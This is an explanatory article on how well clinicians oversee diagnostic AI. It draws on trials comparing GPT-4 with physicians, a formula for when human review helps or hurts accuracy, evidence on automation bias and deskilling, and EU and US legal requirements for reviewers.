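In several trials the model alone outscored the clinicians meant to check it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those with only ordinary references, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Clinicians tested on the same cases by Everett and colleagues came closer to the model's own score, which the researchers attribute to the structured comparison. But their trial did not compare their system with the ordinary chatbot, and clinicians may have grown more used to such tools since the earlier trial. GPT-4 also did better than all four groups of radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues.

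A reviewer can make a model's answers worse as well as better. Suppose the model is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *r* of its errors, as before, and changes a share *h* of its right answers to wrong ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy after review}=a(1-h)+(1-a)r$$

Review improves on the model only if the errors it removes, (1 − *a*)*r*, outnumber those it adds, *ah*. This is the case when

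$$a<\frac{r}{r+h}$$

With the worked example's figures, *r* = 70% and *h* = 2%, review helps as long as the model is right less than 97% of the time. The mammography experiment allows a less optimistic estimate, because readers who received a correct suggestion still gave a wrong rating in about a fifth of cases.

| Readers | Wrong suggestions corrected (*r*) | Right suggestions changed (*h*) | Review helps if suggestions are right less often than |
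|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 72% |

The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. Very experienced readers ended up about as accurate as the suggestions, at about 71%, while inexperienced readers were less accurate, at about 62%.

These rates would also change the result of the 1,000-case example, in which a reviewer who corrected 70% of errors and made no right answers wrong reduced 300 errors to 132 by checking the 400 least confident cases. About 219 errors would remain with the rates of the very experienced readers, and about 285 with those of the inexperienced readers, a reduction that hardly justifies 400 reviews. The experiment was a simulation with no consequences for patients and far more wrong suggestions than a real product would make, so hospitals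 should measure their own rates instead of adopting these.

Rejecting a wrong answer is also easier than finding the right one. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step arguments overrode about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but they also rejected between 6% and 9% of its correct ones. As a group, they were less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which was right in 80% of cases. By the formula above, they therefore replaced fewer than about 37% of its wrong diagnoses with correct ones.

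Doctors may also ignore advice that would have helped them. In the dermatology study, the AI was right in about 79% of the cases shown to primary care physicians. With its help, the physicians named the correct condition first about 33% of the time, three times as often as before but far less often than if they had copied every answer. Being cautious helped them avoid some of the AI's wrong answers, but it also made them miss many right ones.

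The trials undermine the assumption that a model becomes safer whenever a person can overrule it. If the reviewer has no information that the model lacks and is less accurate on that type of case, overrides will on average add errors. Such a reviewer would do better to gather the missing facts or pass the case to a specialist. The trials do not show that hospitals should remove the reviewer, because a clinician with a real patient can carry out an examination, ask another question or find out that the notes belong to somebody else, and these abilities matter little in a written test.

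### Using the AI to check the clinician

The AI can also check the clinician's decisions for mistakes. After seeing the AI's analysis, the group that answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lower in 12 and the same in 83. The AI was most useful in preventing very poor answers. Even so, almost all the clinicians in the trial said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. Their confidence seems to have risen more widely than their scores, so a second opinion can leave the doctor overconfident too.

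A clinician's diagnosis can influence the AI analysis meant to check it. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases after the trial and found that, when the clinician had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. In the clinician-first cases, the AI had been given the clinician's answer and apparently used it. A developer could prevent this by having the model complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

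Human checking works best where it is quick. Sánchez reviews large trials in which doctors looked at suspicious areas that software had marked on an image. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for two human readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, software that marked possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

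Sánchez suggests that the results differ from those in the trials of written diagnosis because a doctor can inspect a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No study has tested this explanation. Clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about eleven minutes on each case, and the physicians in Pakistan had about twelve, with no other patients waiting. Reviewers in a busy clinic may have less time and could well catch fewer errors than the clinicians in these trials did.

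A checker that raises too many alarms uses up that time. Sánchez describes a commercial system for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct, so clinicians had to investigate about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. The clinicians using it could not see this because they each saw the alerts one patient at a time.

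### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Oversight may become less effective if clinicians who rely on AI get less practice. Direct evidence comes mainly from a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, the only such study that Sánchez's search found. The 19 experienced doctors at four centres found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after.

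The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the kind of patients examined without AI could explain some or all of the fall. The confidence interval, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, is also consistent with a small effect. Even if the loss is real, patients may still be better off overall while the software is running. The loss would matter most when the software is unavailable or wrong and the hospital relies on its human reviewer.

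Hospitals could guard against this by having clinicians regularly work through some cases without AI and recording how well they do. Sánchez proposes such audits but notes that nobody has yet shown that they make care safer.

### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias. In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from medical device regulation under federal law. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

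Both rules describe what a reviewer should be able to do, but reviewers in the experiments fell far short of this. The physicians in Pakistan knew about the limits of language models and still followed planted errors. An explanation that lets a professional review the basis for a recommendation can also persuade them to accept a wrong one. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after the answer may raise trust without helping anyone tell right output from wrong.

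Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. In an opinion article from September 2026, Sokol reports that England's National Health Service is facing its first negligence claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to give a better reason than that the system produced it.

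Hospitals could also use such records to check whether review improves accuracy. If a hospital notes the model's answer, the clinician's decision and, once it is known, the correct diagnosis, it can count how many of the model's errors clinicians correct and how many of its correct answers they change to wrong ones. It could then compare the accuracy of reviewed answers with that of the model alone for each type of case, instead of assuming that a clinician's approval makes an answer safe.
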